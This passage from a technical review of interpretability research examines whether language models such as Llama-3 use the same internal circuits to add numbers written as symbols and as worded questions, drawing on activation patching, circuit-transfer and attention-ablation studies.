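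Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, provide the most detailed evidence that the model works out the operation before it calculates. They began with a practical question. When a model gets a word problem wrong without writing out its steps, has it misunderstood the problem or miscalculated? To find out, they tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on four versions of the same school problems. One problem concerns Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes:

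| Task | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 10 |
| Write the expression, without evaluating it | 12 × (50/60) |
| Write the expression when letters replace the numbers | x × (y/60) |
| Evaluate the ready-made expression | 10 |

On GSM8K, a collection of problems that take two to eight steps, the models were better at writing the expression than at evaluating it. Letting them write out their steps raised their accuracy at evaluating expressions by 58.7 percentage points, averaged over four models, but raised their accuracy at writing expressions with letters by only 6.7. The pattern depends on the length of the calculation. On SVAMP, a collection of one-step problems, the small Llama models were often better at evaluating expressions than at writing them.

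These results show that the two skills can come apart when a model performs them separately. To see whether a model also separates them when it answers at once, Cheng and colleagues used a proprietary language model to generate 1,200 templates for short word problems, in pairs that tell nearly the same story with a different operation. For example, someone finds some seashells and then either finds more or loses some to the tide. All the numbers were 50 or below. They applied activation patching at the answer position of Llama-3-8B with two kinds of prompt pair. Pairs with the same numbers and different operations showed where the operation matters, and pairs with the same operation and different numbers showed where the operands matter. Together with readings of which words and numbers each layer's vector favoured, the results gave this sequence:

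1. Around layers 13 and 14, attention brings the operation to the answer position.
2. Around layers 15 and 16, attention brings the operands.
3. From about layer 18, the MLPs produce the answer.

The heads that copy the operands in four-token symbolic prompts are also in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B. The head that reads the "+" sign in those prompts is in layer 2. A word problem has no "+" sign, so information about the operation may take a different path through the model.

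The next experiment tested what each layer's state contains. Cheng and colleagues took a problem that amounts to 5 + 3 = 8 and copied its whole state at the answer position, one layer at a time, into a run on a problem that amounts to 11 − 7 = 4. If a layer holds the operation but not yet the numbers, the model should add 11 and 7 and favour 18, which is the answer to neither problem. The probability of 18 began to rise when they copied layer 13 and peaked at layer 14. It fell from layer 15, where the copied state also carried the numbers 5 and 3. By layer 18, the model gave 8 a probability close to 1.

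In a second version, Cheng and colleagues took the state from a problem with letters instead of numbers. One such problem amounts to x − y, so its state could not pass on any operands or numerical answer. When they copied that state into a run on 5 + 3, the probability of 2 rose from layer 13 onward and that of 8 fell, until the model preferred 2. The effect was nearly the same when the two problems had unrelated stories, and it also appeared when the copied operation was multiplication or division. The same sequence occurred in later layers in two Qwen2.5 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the operation appeared in layers 18 to 20 and the calculation began around layer 22 or 23.

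This is strong evidence that the model represents the operation in the same way across different stories, and that later layers apply it to whatever numbers the problem contains. But all the prompts were word problems, including the "symbolic" ones, which were word problems with letters. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the "+" in "5 + 3 =" produces the same representation. It also replaced the state of a whole layer, so it doesn't show which heads and neurons produced that state. The same heads might process every story, as in the first view, or different heads might produce the same result.

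### Different computations under one name

Rai and colleagues start from a weakness in the usual method for finding circuits. The method averages each connection's score over a whole set of prompts and returns one circuit, so it cannot show when a model uses one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the other half.

They demonstrated this by mixing additions with a very different task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. The faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B, for circuits with 5 per cent of the connections, were:

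| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. It is largely the two circuits combined: 28 per cent of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition, 55 per cent only in the one for boxes and 2 per cent in neither. A circuit found on pooled wordings could also be a composite. If a circuit scored well on sums in six phrasings, like those in the MIB benchmark, that would not show that the six share a mechanism.

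Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of four tasks by changing syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They regard those seven pairs as their best evidence for separate mechanisms, but none involved arithmetic, so for addition their results favour partial sharing over complete separation.

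Other work also treats sharing as a matter of degree. De Varda and colleagues argue that the amount of shared circuitry predicts whether a model that can add in one format can also add in another. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes a method for changing single digits of the answer by adding a fixed direction to the vector at the answer position. Directions learned on prompts of the form "Calculate: a+b=" worked about as well under two paraphrases but markedly worse under a third. The paper does not investigate why. The cause could lie in the calculation stage or in how the model handled that prompt as a whole.

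### What each view predicts

The views differ in what they imply for four kinds of test:

| Test | One mechanism | Shared calculation, separate reading | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | High in every layer | High among late neurons, low among the parts that read the prompt | Low in the calculation stage too, or different for each pair of wordings |
| Circuit transfer | Works in both directions | Works in both directions for the late neurons, but the full circuit lacks the other wording's reading parts | Fails in one or both directions |
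| Ablating parts found on symbols | Harms every wording equally | Late neurons harm every wording, reading parts mostly their own | Harms mostly symbols |
| Swapping internal values | Has the predicted effect at every stage | Has the predicted effect once the operands have reached the answer position, but may fail earlier | Has no effect, produces a wrong number, or works only for some wordings |

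"High" overlap here means about as high as the overlap between two circuits found on different sums in the same wording.

The first two views make the same predictions about the late neurons, so telling them apart requires testing the attention heads and earlier layers. The third view differs from both on the calculation stage. Its graded version is harder to test because almost any intermediate result fits it. It becomes testable when its proponents predict which wordings should share more, or what should follow from more sharing. De Varda and colleagues do the latter by linking sharing to accuracy.

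### What accuracy and overlap can show

Accuracy is the weakest evidence for telling these views apart, because neither equal nor unequal scores across wordings identify the mechanism. Llama-3.2-1B solves 21 per cent of multiplication problems written in symbols and 73 per cent of those written in Python, but Naganna and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind to different activations in shared neurons.

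Overlap is the next kind of evidence. It shows which parts of the model two circuits share, but not what those parts did. What an attention head passes on depends on which token it attends to, and an MLP block contains thousands of neurons that can be active in different combinations. In one of the Gemma-2 models that Li and Subramani tested, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks for logic puzzles and for the sentence about Mary, John and the drink were identical, but that does not show that the model solves the two tasks in the same way. Tasks that shared a multiple-choice layout also had some of the highest overlaps, so a similar layout may raise overlap even when the content differs.

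A single head can change its role too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares two orders of the names in that sentence, "When Mary and John went" and "When John and Mary went", each followed by "John gave". One head that helps supply the missing name matters in both orders but responds to different signals in each. The paper also reports the reverse, a head in layer 3 and another in layer 4 that use closely matching signals in the two orders.

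The clearest case of different parts doing similar work comes from models that accept images as well as text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three such models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In the arithmetic task, the model received a calculation such as "56 + 14" either as text or as a picture of the same characters on a white background. They looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8 in each version and divided it into three sections:

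- The data section handles the text or image that contains the information.
- The query section handles the words that state the task.
- The generation section works at the answer position.

After correction for chance, the text and image circuits overlapped by only 0.18 on average. The overlap was close to zero in the data section, 0.12 in the query section and 0.38 in the generation section. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped sections between the circuits, for example testing the text circuit with the image circuit's generation section. Swapping the query or generation sections had little effect on faithfulness, despite the low overlap. Swapping the data sections reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen parts.

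The exchange suggests that the models' mechanisms for images and text differ mainly in reading, as the second view predicts for wordings. Overlap alone would have suggested that they differ throughout. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the vectors for image tokens resemble those for text only in later layers, after the model has passed their information on. Copying these late vectors back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text. A model can therefore do worse on one form of a problem because it finishes reading that form too late, even if the later steps work.

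Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a model would have several sets of parts that can do the same job. Many parts add to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer as long as its total score is far enough ahead. As a simplified example, suppose four parts add 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the total must be at least 4. The parts that add 3 and 1 are enough, and so are the two that add 2, though the pairs share no parts. A large model has an enormous number of possible combinations. Chen and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap must exist for the same task.

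Their experiments on GPT-2 also show how hard it is to identify an essential part. For the sentence about Mary and John, they found a chain of three connections that gave the right name 86.7 per cent of the time on its own. Cutting any one of the three in the intact model left accuracy above 99 per cent, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. When they excluded all three connections from their search, they found a good circuit for each name order separately, but none for both orders together. The three connections therefore seemed indispensable only when the researchers pooled the two orders.

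Differences between circuits can also come from the method used to find them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five small models. The model reads six words, then some unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. The conditions differed only in how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches on words of the same frequency. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency also helped the model copy words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

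Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts of the model, and the tests detected differences in both the circuits and their function. The study shows that a comparison between wordings should include several circuits from the same wording, to measure how much circuits differ even when the wording stays the same. It doesn't show that different wordings share a mechanism, because it did not vary phrasing.

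### What circuit transfer adds

Circuit transfer is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than circuit overlap because it tests whether the circuit for one task works on the other. Hanna and colleagues state the underlying assumption that if a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks, the circuit for each should be faithful on the other. Transfer in both directions is better evidence of a common mechanism than transfer in only one because, as Rai and colleagues point out, two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

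The result depends on how strict the test is. A lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of a selected part, while a strict one keeps only the connections that the search selected. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit for symbols might therefore seem to work on questions only because the test kept connections outside the circuit.

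A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because if several sets of parts can add, the search on symbols may have found one that lacks a connection needed for questions. A successful transfer shows that the same parts are sufficient for both wordings, but not that they hold the same information at the same point.

### What swapped values add

Swapping internal values between wordings tests that directly, and it is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence when the researchers can predict a specific new answer. An experiment in *Beyond Language* (2026) does not meet this condition. It copied the state at the last token from a prompt in English prose into a run on the same content in mathematical notation. On average, 65 to 73 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 16 to 22 per cent when the receiving prompt was code. This suggests that prose and notation have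 more compatible states than prose and code, but the output could also stay much the same because the two prompts already lead to similar predictions. The answer of 18 in the experiment of Cheng and colleagues is more informative, because neither prompt would produce it alone.

The same idea can test whether symbols and questions represent operands in the same way. The following example is a made-up illustration. The receiving prompt is "31 + 12 =", with the answer 43. The other prompt is "What is the sum of 40 and 25?", with the answer 65. The experimenter finds the state that carries the second operand to the answer position in each run, such as the output of the heads that copy it, and puts the state from the question into the symbolic run. The output indicates what the state contained:

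| Output | Sum | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 31 + 12 | The swap had no effect |
| 56 | 31 + 25 | The model used the operand from the question, so the two wordings share an operand code |
| 65 | 40 + 25 | The swap copied the finished answer |
| 71 | 31 + 40 | The state carried the question's first operand |
| Another number | – | The symbolic run could not use the state properly |

A swap can test the effect of wording only if it comes after the surrounding words have had a chance to affect the operand and before the sum has formed. Swapping the vectors of the number tokens before the first layer has the same effect as typing 25 instead of 12, so the answer is bound to be 56. Swapping the whole state at the answer position after the last layer is bound to give 65, because the model predicts the answer from that state alone.

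An output of 43 doesn't prove that the codes are separate either, because other heads may still have supplied the 12. The experimenter should therefore run the same swap with "40 + 25 =" in place of the question. Suppose this control produces answers that use the swapped-in operand, as 56 does, in 80 of 100 pairs of sums. If swapping from the question produces such answers in 76 pairs, the two wordings have nearly interchangeable codes for the operand. If it does so in only 20, they share the code weakly. A swap in the other direction, from symbols into the question, would show whether the result depends on which wording receives the state.

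Even if the swap reliably gives 56, the model might still use one set of neurons to add in symbols and another to add in questions. The calculation after the swap takes place in the symbolic run, so the result would also be 56 if both sets read the same operand code. To rule this out, the experimenter can ablate the late neurons found on symbols while the model answers the question, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random neurons. If the model can no longer add in the question, the two wordings depend on the same calculation stage. The experimenter can then separate the first two views by ablating the heads that carry the operands in symbols. If the model still answers the question correctly, it can read the question through other heads.

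## Whether a circuit found on symbols also works on questions

Rai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a circuit transfers between symbols and questions. They found a circuit on one wording, ablated everything outside it and tested the model on addition in the other wording. The model could still add with almost no loss in performance, even though the circuits for the two wordings shared only about half their connections.

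### The test and its scores

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The symbolic prompts looked like "10 + 50 =". The questions used one of three phrasings, "addition of", "sum of" or "How much is", and each ended with "Answer:". The model answers 97.2 per cent of the symbolic prompts correctly and at least 99.6 per cent of the questions.

For each wording, Rai and colleagues scored the model's connections on 600 prompts, using integrated gradients, and kept the top 5 per cent. Llama has roughly a million connections, so each circuit contains about 50,000. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 test prompts. For example, when the symbolic circuit ran on a question about 20 and 40, the connections outside it carried values from the same question with other numbers, such as 31 and 12.

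A circuit of this kind lists which parts of the model are connected, regardless of token position, so a circuit found on a short symbolic prompt can run on a longer question. Hanna and colleagues explain that each part of the circuit computes its output from whatever reaches it, including the wrong values from outside the circuit. No values inside the circuit are filled in from a clean run, so the circuit has to carry the 20 and the 40 all the way from the prompt to the answer.

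These are the faithfulness scores:

| Circuit found on | Symbols | "addition of" | "sum of" | "How much is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 0.93 | 1.00 | – | – |
| "addition of" | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| "sum of" | – | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| "How much is" | – | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The dashes mark combinations outside the comparison, which paired symbols with only one of the three phrasings. On that phrasing, the symbolic circuit scores 1.00, so it fully preserves the model's preference for the right answer. The question circuit scores 0.90 on symbols. These scores measure how far the right answer is ahead, not the percentage of sums the circuit gets right.

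Both circuits score 0.07 higher on questions than on symbols, and the symbolic circuit scores 0.03 higher than the question circuit on both wordings. Neither circuit therefore has an advantage on its own wording. We can measure that advantage by adding the two scores that the circuits get on their own wordings and subtracting the two they get on each other's: (0.93 + 0.97) − (1.00 + 0.90) = 0. The same calculation gives 1.57 when comparing addition with the task of naming the object in a given box.

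Circuits with 50,000 connections score much lower on addition when they were found on other tasks, so the high scores can't be explained by circuit size alone. On symbolic sums, the circuit for the box task scores 0.12, and the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John scores 0.15. A circuit for continuing a repeated list of names reaches 0.55, still well below 0.90, perhaps because that task also requires the model to bring information from earlier tokens to the last one. According to an earlier version of the paper, however, even the box circuit can add once it includes about 20 per cent of the model's connections. A successful transfer between circuits that large would therefore be little evidence that the model adds the same way in both cases.

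### Different connections, same performance

The overlaps give a different impression. This table shows them with the share of connections that two circuits of equal size have in common at each level:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Connections in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets of 5 per cent | 0.026 | 5% |
| Addition and the box task | 0.26 | 41% |
| Symbols and "addition of" questions | 0.35 | 52% |
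| Symbolic sums of two and of three numbers | 0.36 | 53% |
| Two of the question phrasings | 0.51 to 0.56 | 68 to 72% |
| Two halves of the same dataset | 0.58 | 73% |

The figure for addition and the box task comes from the earlier version of the paper. Rephrasing a question changes the circuit hardly more than using a different sample of prompts does. Replacing symbols with a question changes it much more, about as much as adding a third number to the sum. The overlap between the symbol and question circuits, 0.35, is closer to the overlap between addition and the box task than to the overlap between two halves of one dataset. Someone who saw only these overlaps would probably predict that the symbolic circuit fails on questions.

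Other pairs of prompt types show how unreliable such a prediction is. In a version of the Mary and John sentence, Rai and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". In the box task, they listed eight objects and varied which box the prompt asked about. The last two columns give faithfulness with the prompts' own circuit, followed by faithfulness with the other circuit in the pair:

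| Pair | Overlap | On the first type | On the second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols and question (Llama) | 0.35 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| Names and letter labels (Llama) | 0.38 | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.78 |
| Third and eighth box (Qwen2.5) | 0.46 | 1.08, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.39 |

The circuits for the third and eighth boxes have more in common than the circuits for symbols and questions do, but the circuit for the third box loses more than half its faithfulness when it is used on the eighth.

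Circuits can differ and still transfer partly because of the cut-off. The method ranks about a million connections and keeps the top 50,000. A connection in 49,000th place on one sample of prompts may drop to 51,000th on another and leave the circuit, although its contribution has barely changed. This helps explain why two halves of the same dataset give circuits that differ in about a quarter of their connections. Connections near the cut-off have the lowest scores in the circuit, so losing some of them does little harm.

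Bayat Makou and colleagues tested such unstable connections in their copying task. Some connections appeared only in the circuit for one range of word frequency, and only 1 to 2 per cent of these were stable across repeated searches. On their own, the connections specific to one range gave an accuracy of 0 per cent. Added to the connections common to all the circuits, they raised accuracy, and the gain on words of other frequencies was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on words in their own range.

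Noise explains only part of the result for addition, though, because switching from symbols to questions does affect which connections rank highest. The overlap between symbols and questions is 0.23 below that of the two halves, while the overlaps between question phrasings are only 0.02 to 0.07 below it. Those smaller differences are close to the ones in the copying study, where circuits for different frequencies overlapped 0.01 to 0.03 less than circuits from repeated searches on the same frequency.

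One possible reason is that a question gives information about the numbers more routes to the answer position. In "10 + 50 =", the last token comes directly after the second number, but in the question, the tokens for "?" and "Answer" come between them, and the information could pass through those positions. If the direct and indirect routes can each carry enough information, the ranking may place different ones higher in the two wordings. It is also possible that the 26,000 or so connections common to both circuits account for nearly all of their performance. Running only those connections on both wordings would test this.

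### Grouping prompts by the connections they use

Rai and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't assume one circuit for a whole set of prompts. It works as follows:

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score.
3. Compress each list into 20 numbers, so that prompts that rely on similar connections lie close together.
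4. Group neighbouring prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, which has no information about their task or wording.
5. Find a separate circuit for each group.

The researchers applied the method to a mixture of 13 types of prompt from four tasks. In Llama, it formed 11 groups, none of which combined prompts from different tasks. Symbolic sums of two numbers, symbolic sums of three numbers and "addition of" questions fell into separate groups. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used only two-number symbolic sums and "addition of" questions and set the number of groups to two. The method separated the two wordings without error. Among the three question phrasings, "How much is" formed its own group, while the other two shared groups.

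So you can tell from each prompt's pattern of important connections whether the sum was in symbols or in a question. This doesn't mean that the model adds in two ways. Sums of two and of three numbers also separated perfectly, yet their circuits are interchangeable, with both scoring 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums. The number of groups doesn't show how many mechanisms there are either. When the number was set automatically, the method typically split mixtures of two or three types of prompt into about ten groups.

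*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) identifies the critical connections for individual prompts in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The prompt templates form two clearly separate groups, and the paper concludes that the template influences which circuit the model uses. This is also true of addition in the narrow sense that the wording changes which connections matter most. But the addition results show that two groups can be perfectly separate even when the circuit for each works just as well on the other. Showing that the groups reflect different computations would also require showing that the circuits fail to transfer.

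### When a small loss counts as a failed transfer

Rai and colleagues classify each transfer as a success or a failure by its shortfall, which is the score of the circuit found on the target wording minus the score of the transferred circuit on the same test prompts. When the question circuit is tested on symbols, the shortfall is 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The earlier version of the paper instead compared the question circuit's score on symbols with its score on questions, which gives 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. The newer measure is fairer because both circuits score lower on symbolic prompts, and that difference does not measure transfer.

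Some shortfall may arise by chance, because the scores depend on which 200 prompts are in the test set. To estimate how much, the researchers calculate a noise floor for each wording:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculate the faithfulness of the wording's own circuit on them.
2. Do the same with a second random draw and note the difference between the two scores.
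3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The floor is the 95th percentile of the differences, the value that all but the largest 5 per cent stay below.

A transfer fails if its shortfall is greater than the larger of the two wordings' floors. For arithmetic, the floors range from 1.3 to 3.1 points.

The five arithmetic pairs are symbols with "addition of" questions, the three pairs of question phrasings, and two-number with three-number sums. By this rule, the circuits transfer in both directions for three pairs and in only one direction for the other two, which Rai and colleagues don't name. The loss is small, since the largest shortfall in the arithmetic results is 0.03, which occurs when the question circuit is tested on symbols and when the "How much is" circuit is tested on "sum of" questions.

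A shortfall above the floor is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test prompts, but it may be too small to matter. For example, if the right answer's lead is 10 logits larger in the intact model than in the empty circuit, a shortfall of 0.03 reduces the lead by 0.3 logits. The shortfalls ranged from 5.9 to 53.8 points in the study's seven pairs with failures in both directions, none of which involved arithmetic.

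The low floors also make the rule stricter for arithmetic than for other tasks. In the box task, the floors range from 5.5 to 21.9 points, so a shortfall of 3 points would have counted as a successful transfer. Counting one-way pairs is therefore a poor way to compare tasks or to judge how much the wording of a sum matters.

The floor is too low in one respect, because it covers only the choice of test prompts. The circuit would also have been somewhat different if the researchers had found it on another 600 prompts. Their results with plain edge attribution patching, a simpler scoring method, provide a rough check. The question circuit then scores 0.92 on symbols and the symbolic circuit 0.89, so the gap of 0.03 is reversed. This makes it doubtful that the question circuit lacks anything that symbolic sums need. The largest arithmetic shortfall with the simpler method is 0.08, which occurs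 when the circuit found on two-number sums is tested on three-number sums, both written in symbols.

### Whether a faithful circuit could hide two mechanisms

The same study warns against treating a high faithfulness score as proof of a single mechanism. The circuit found on an equal mixture of additions and box prompts was faithful on both tasks (0.92 and 0.70), although neither task's own circuit worked on the other. The researchers tested ten combinations of model and task pair with the integrated-gradients method. Every equal-mixture circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while most single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task.

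A circuit can cover a second task even when that task makes up only a small share of the prompts. In the earlier version of the paper, a circuit found only on box prompts scored 0.06 on addition, but the score rose to 0.87 when a tenth of the prompts were additions. Mixing does not always produce a circuit that covers both tasks, however. With the simpler scoring method, the circuit from the equal mixture of additions and boxes scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mixing can happen without showing up in the faithfulness score.

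This doesn't undermine the result for addition, because each circuit in the transfer test was found using a single wording. It would if one circuit had been found on a mix of symbols and questions and then reported to work on both. The 600 prompts used to find the symbolic circuit included no questions, so the method couldn't have added connections because questions need them. The simplest explanation for the circuit's success on questions is that the connections that matter for symbols include enough of those that matter for questions.

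The warning still applies within each wording. A model might, for example, handle sums with a carry differently from sums without one. If the 600 symbolic prompts included both kinds, the symbolic circuit would combine the two mechanisms, and it could still work on questions because the model uses the same two there. Which mechanism the model used would then depend on the numbers, not the wording.

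Transfer could also occur if the model runs two mechanisms in both wordings. It might rely mainly on one for symbols and the other for questions, even though either would be enough alone. Each circuit would then work on both wordings, as in the experiment. Ruling this out would require removing the symbolic circuit from the intact model and checking whether the model can still answer questions.

Such a removal would need a baseline. Li and Subramani found that, with circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Lower accuracy on questions after removing the symbolic circuit would therefore be evidence of shared addition only if removing a box circuit of the same size lowered it much less.

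### What the corrupted prompts leave out

The evidence comes only from Llama, and only from numbers that are single tokens in its vocabulary. GPT-2 produced the expected token for none of the symbolic sums and Qwen2.5 for 28.6 per cent, but these figures are hard to interpret because the expected token is usually only part of the answer. Llama answers nearly every prompt correctly, so the experiment also can't show why a model sometimes succeeds with one wording and fails with another.

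A more important limit is that the search may miss the parts of the model that recognise "addition" or "+", because the corrupted version of each prompt changes the numbers but keeps the wording, so both versions ask for an addition. Leaving these parts out doesn't lower the circuit's faithfulness. When the symbolic circuit runs on a question, the values it receives from the rest of the model contain the wrong numbers but still contain the signal to add, so the circuit doesn't have to find that signal in the question.

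The symbolic circuit had enough of the connections that bring the numbers in from a question, and enough of those that turn the numbers into a sum. It should have lacked the first kind if the model read each wording with different parts, even if it shared the calculation. This is evidence against a complete separation between the wordings at either stage. But the circuits could miss a difference in how the model recognises the operation. That is a likely place for a difference, because a symbolic prompt has a plus sign where a question has a word.

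Changing the operation instead of the numbers, as de Varda and colleagues do in their own study, would fill this gap. The clean prompt could be "Question: How much is 40 plus 20? Answer:" and the corrupted one "Question: How much is 40 minus 20? Answer:". Connections outside the circuit would then carry a signal to subtract, so a circuit found on "40 + 20 =" and "40 − 20 =" would have to pick up the operation from the word "plus". If the circuit gave 60, the two wordings would also share enough of the parts that carry the operation. If it gave 20, while the circuit from the original test still worked, the wordings would differ in how the model recognises that it has to add.

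## Whether wording changes how the numbers reach the answer position

The symbolic circuit that Rai and colleagues found also works on questions, so it must be able to bring in the numbers from either wording. Its score doesn't show which layers move the numbers or which tokens they come from. To study this directly, Mamidanna and colleagues removed as much of the communication between tokens in Llama-3-8B as they could without ruining its arithmetic, then tested the reduced model on six wordings.

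### Averaging away the other numbers

By the middle layers, each token's vector could already contain information about all the numbers before it. It is also possible that the tokens have exchanged nothing about the numbers by then. To find out, Mamidanna and colleagues developed context-aware mean ablation, which gives each token an average vector. The average preserves the token itself and the kind of prompt around it, but no other number. For "20+40=" it works like this:

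1. Choose how many layers to cover, for example the first 15.
2. Leave the vector of 20 alone. Only a marker that opens every prompt comes before it, so it can't contain information about another number.
3. Run the model on prompts that begin "7+", "63+" and so on, and average the vectors at the plus sign. The average reflects a plus sign after some number, but not after 20 in particular.
4. Do the same at the 40, using "7+40", "63+40" and so on. The average keeps the 40 and its place as the second number, but loses the 20.
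5. At the "=", average over both numbers, so that only the fact that this is an addition remains.
6. Put these vectors into the run on "20+40=" after the 15th layer and let the remaining layers continue from there.

In general, the replacement for the vector of token xₜ is a conditional average:

x̃ₜ = E[vector at position t after L layers | the token at position t is xₜ]

If the model still answers 60, the first 15 layers did not need to exchange information about the numbers.

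Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways of isolating the tokens: copying each token's initial vector forward, running each token through the early layers by itself, letting each token attend only to itself and the opening marker, and averaging over random text. None preserved a single correct answer. The researchers attribute the failures partly to giving the later layers vectors unlike those they normally receive, and partly to the loss of context. The early layers therefore seem to prepare each number for its role in an addition, even though they don't need to combine it with the other number.

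### Restricting what attention can read

The other tool, attention-based peeking, controls which tokens a head can read in a given layer. A head normally gives every earlier token a score and converts these scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so the head can't read that token. Unlike averaging, which has to start at the bottom of the model, this restriction can apply to any layer.

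In the researchers' two settings, a token could attend either to everything before it or only to itself and the opening marker. They always kept the marker available because attention heads put a lot of weight on it, and the model breaks down without it.

### Two layers of transfer

Mamidanna and colleagues applied the tools in order, using sums of three numbers such as "20 + 40 + 15 = ". They count Llama's 32 layers from 0 to 31. Averaging over layers 0 to 14 did little harm, but performance collapsed when they included layer 15. Next, they stopped every token except the last from reading other tokens in the remaining layers, which made no difference. Finally, they shortened the period in which the last token could read the others, and two layers turned out to be enough. The pared-down model looks like this:

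| Layers | Last token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Average vector, without the numbers | Average vector, with only the token's own number |
| 15 and 16 | Reads every token | Read only themselves and the opening marker |
| 17 to 31 | Reads only itself and the opening marker | Read only themselves and the opening marker |

Faithfulness has a simpler meaning in this study than in the circuit studies. It is the share of the full model's correct answers that the pared-down model keeps:

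faithfulness = P(pared-down model is right | full model is right)

For sums of three numbers, the score is 0.995. The model can therefore collect all three numbers at the last token and do the whole calculation there. It doesn't have to add 20 and 40 at the position of the 40 and then add 15 to the result.

A pared-down model shows what is sufficient, but the intact model might work differently. To check, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the other tokens in the intact model, one layer at a time. Blocking this attention in layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every type of sum they tested, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two types.

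*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* finds the same boundary in the unrestricted model, with prompts such as "Calculate: 123+456= ". The last token's vector was copied from a run on one sum into a run on another. The model never gave the first sum's answer when the vector was copied after layer 15 or earlier, and always gave it when the vector was copied after layer 16 or later. (The paper counts layers from 1, so it calls these layers 16 and 17.) Switching off all attention from layer 17 onward preserved at least 99.9 per cent of correct answers, but switching it off in layer 16 as well left almost none.

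Neither experiment shows how the operation reaches the last token. The averages are taken over prompts that differ only in their numbers, so they keep the plus sign and everything the model has derived from it. This may explain a result that Mamidanna and colleagues leave unexplained. In the intact model, attention in layer 13 matters for sums that begin with a subtraction, but the pared-down model has no working attention in that layer and still keeps 99.5% of the correct answers on A − B − C. If layer 13 carries the signs, the averages would supply them anyway. That role for layer 13 would fit the word problems of Cheng and colleagues, in which the operation arrives around layers 13 and 14.

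### The heads that carry the numbers

Layers 15 and 16 contain 64 attention heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one by one from the pared-down model, each time choosing the head whose loss did the least harm. On A + B + C, accuracy was still 95.5 per cent with five heads left and 93 per cent with four. Removing one more lowered it to 64.5 per cent, and with only two left it was 8.5 per cent. Three of the last four heads each read one number from the last token's position:

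| Head | What it reads in A + B + C |
|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | First number |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Second number |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Third number |

The fourth is head 1 in layer 16. All four are also among the eight most important heads for A + B − C. When the researchers repeated the procedure on A + B + C without the other restrictions, the same five heads ranked highest, and together they kept 98.8 per cent accuracy.

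Nikankin and colleagues had found two of these heads in four-token prompts, where the heads also read the first and second numbers. In those prompts, the second number comes directly before the "=". In the longer sum, a third number comes between them, but head 13 in layer 15 still reads the second, so it doesn't just read whichever number is closest to the end.

This ranking covers only sums written in symbols, so the model could use other heads in the same two layers when the sum is worded as a question. It is unlikely to use an entirely different set, because the symbolic circuit that Rai and colleagues found includes attention heads and also works on questions in a closely related model. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) also reports similar circuits, including their attention components, when number words replace digits.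 But these circuits don't show which tokens each head reads. Ranking the 64 heads again on questions would show whether the same ones matter, and checking where those heads attend would show whether they read the same tokens.

### The same two layers on six wordings

Mamidanna and colleagues then applied the same schedule to other wordings, with one template for each. The schedule has 15 layers of averaging, two of transfer and 15 of calculation at the last token. The last two columns give the share of the full model's correct answers that the pared-down model also gets right.

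| Prompt for addition | Full model's accuracy on addition | Kept, addition | Kept, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B= | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.987 |
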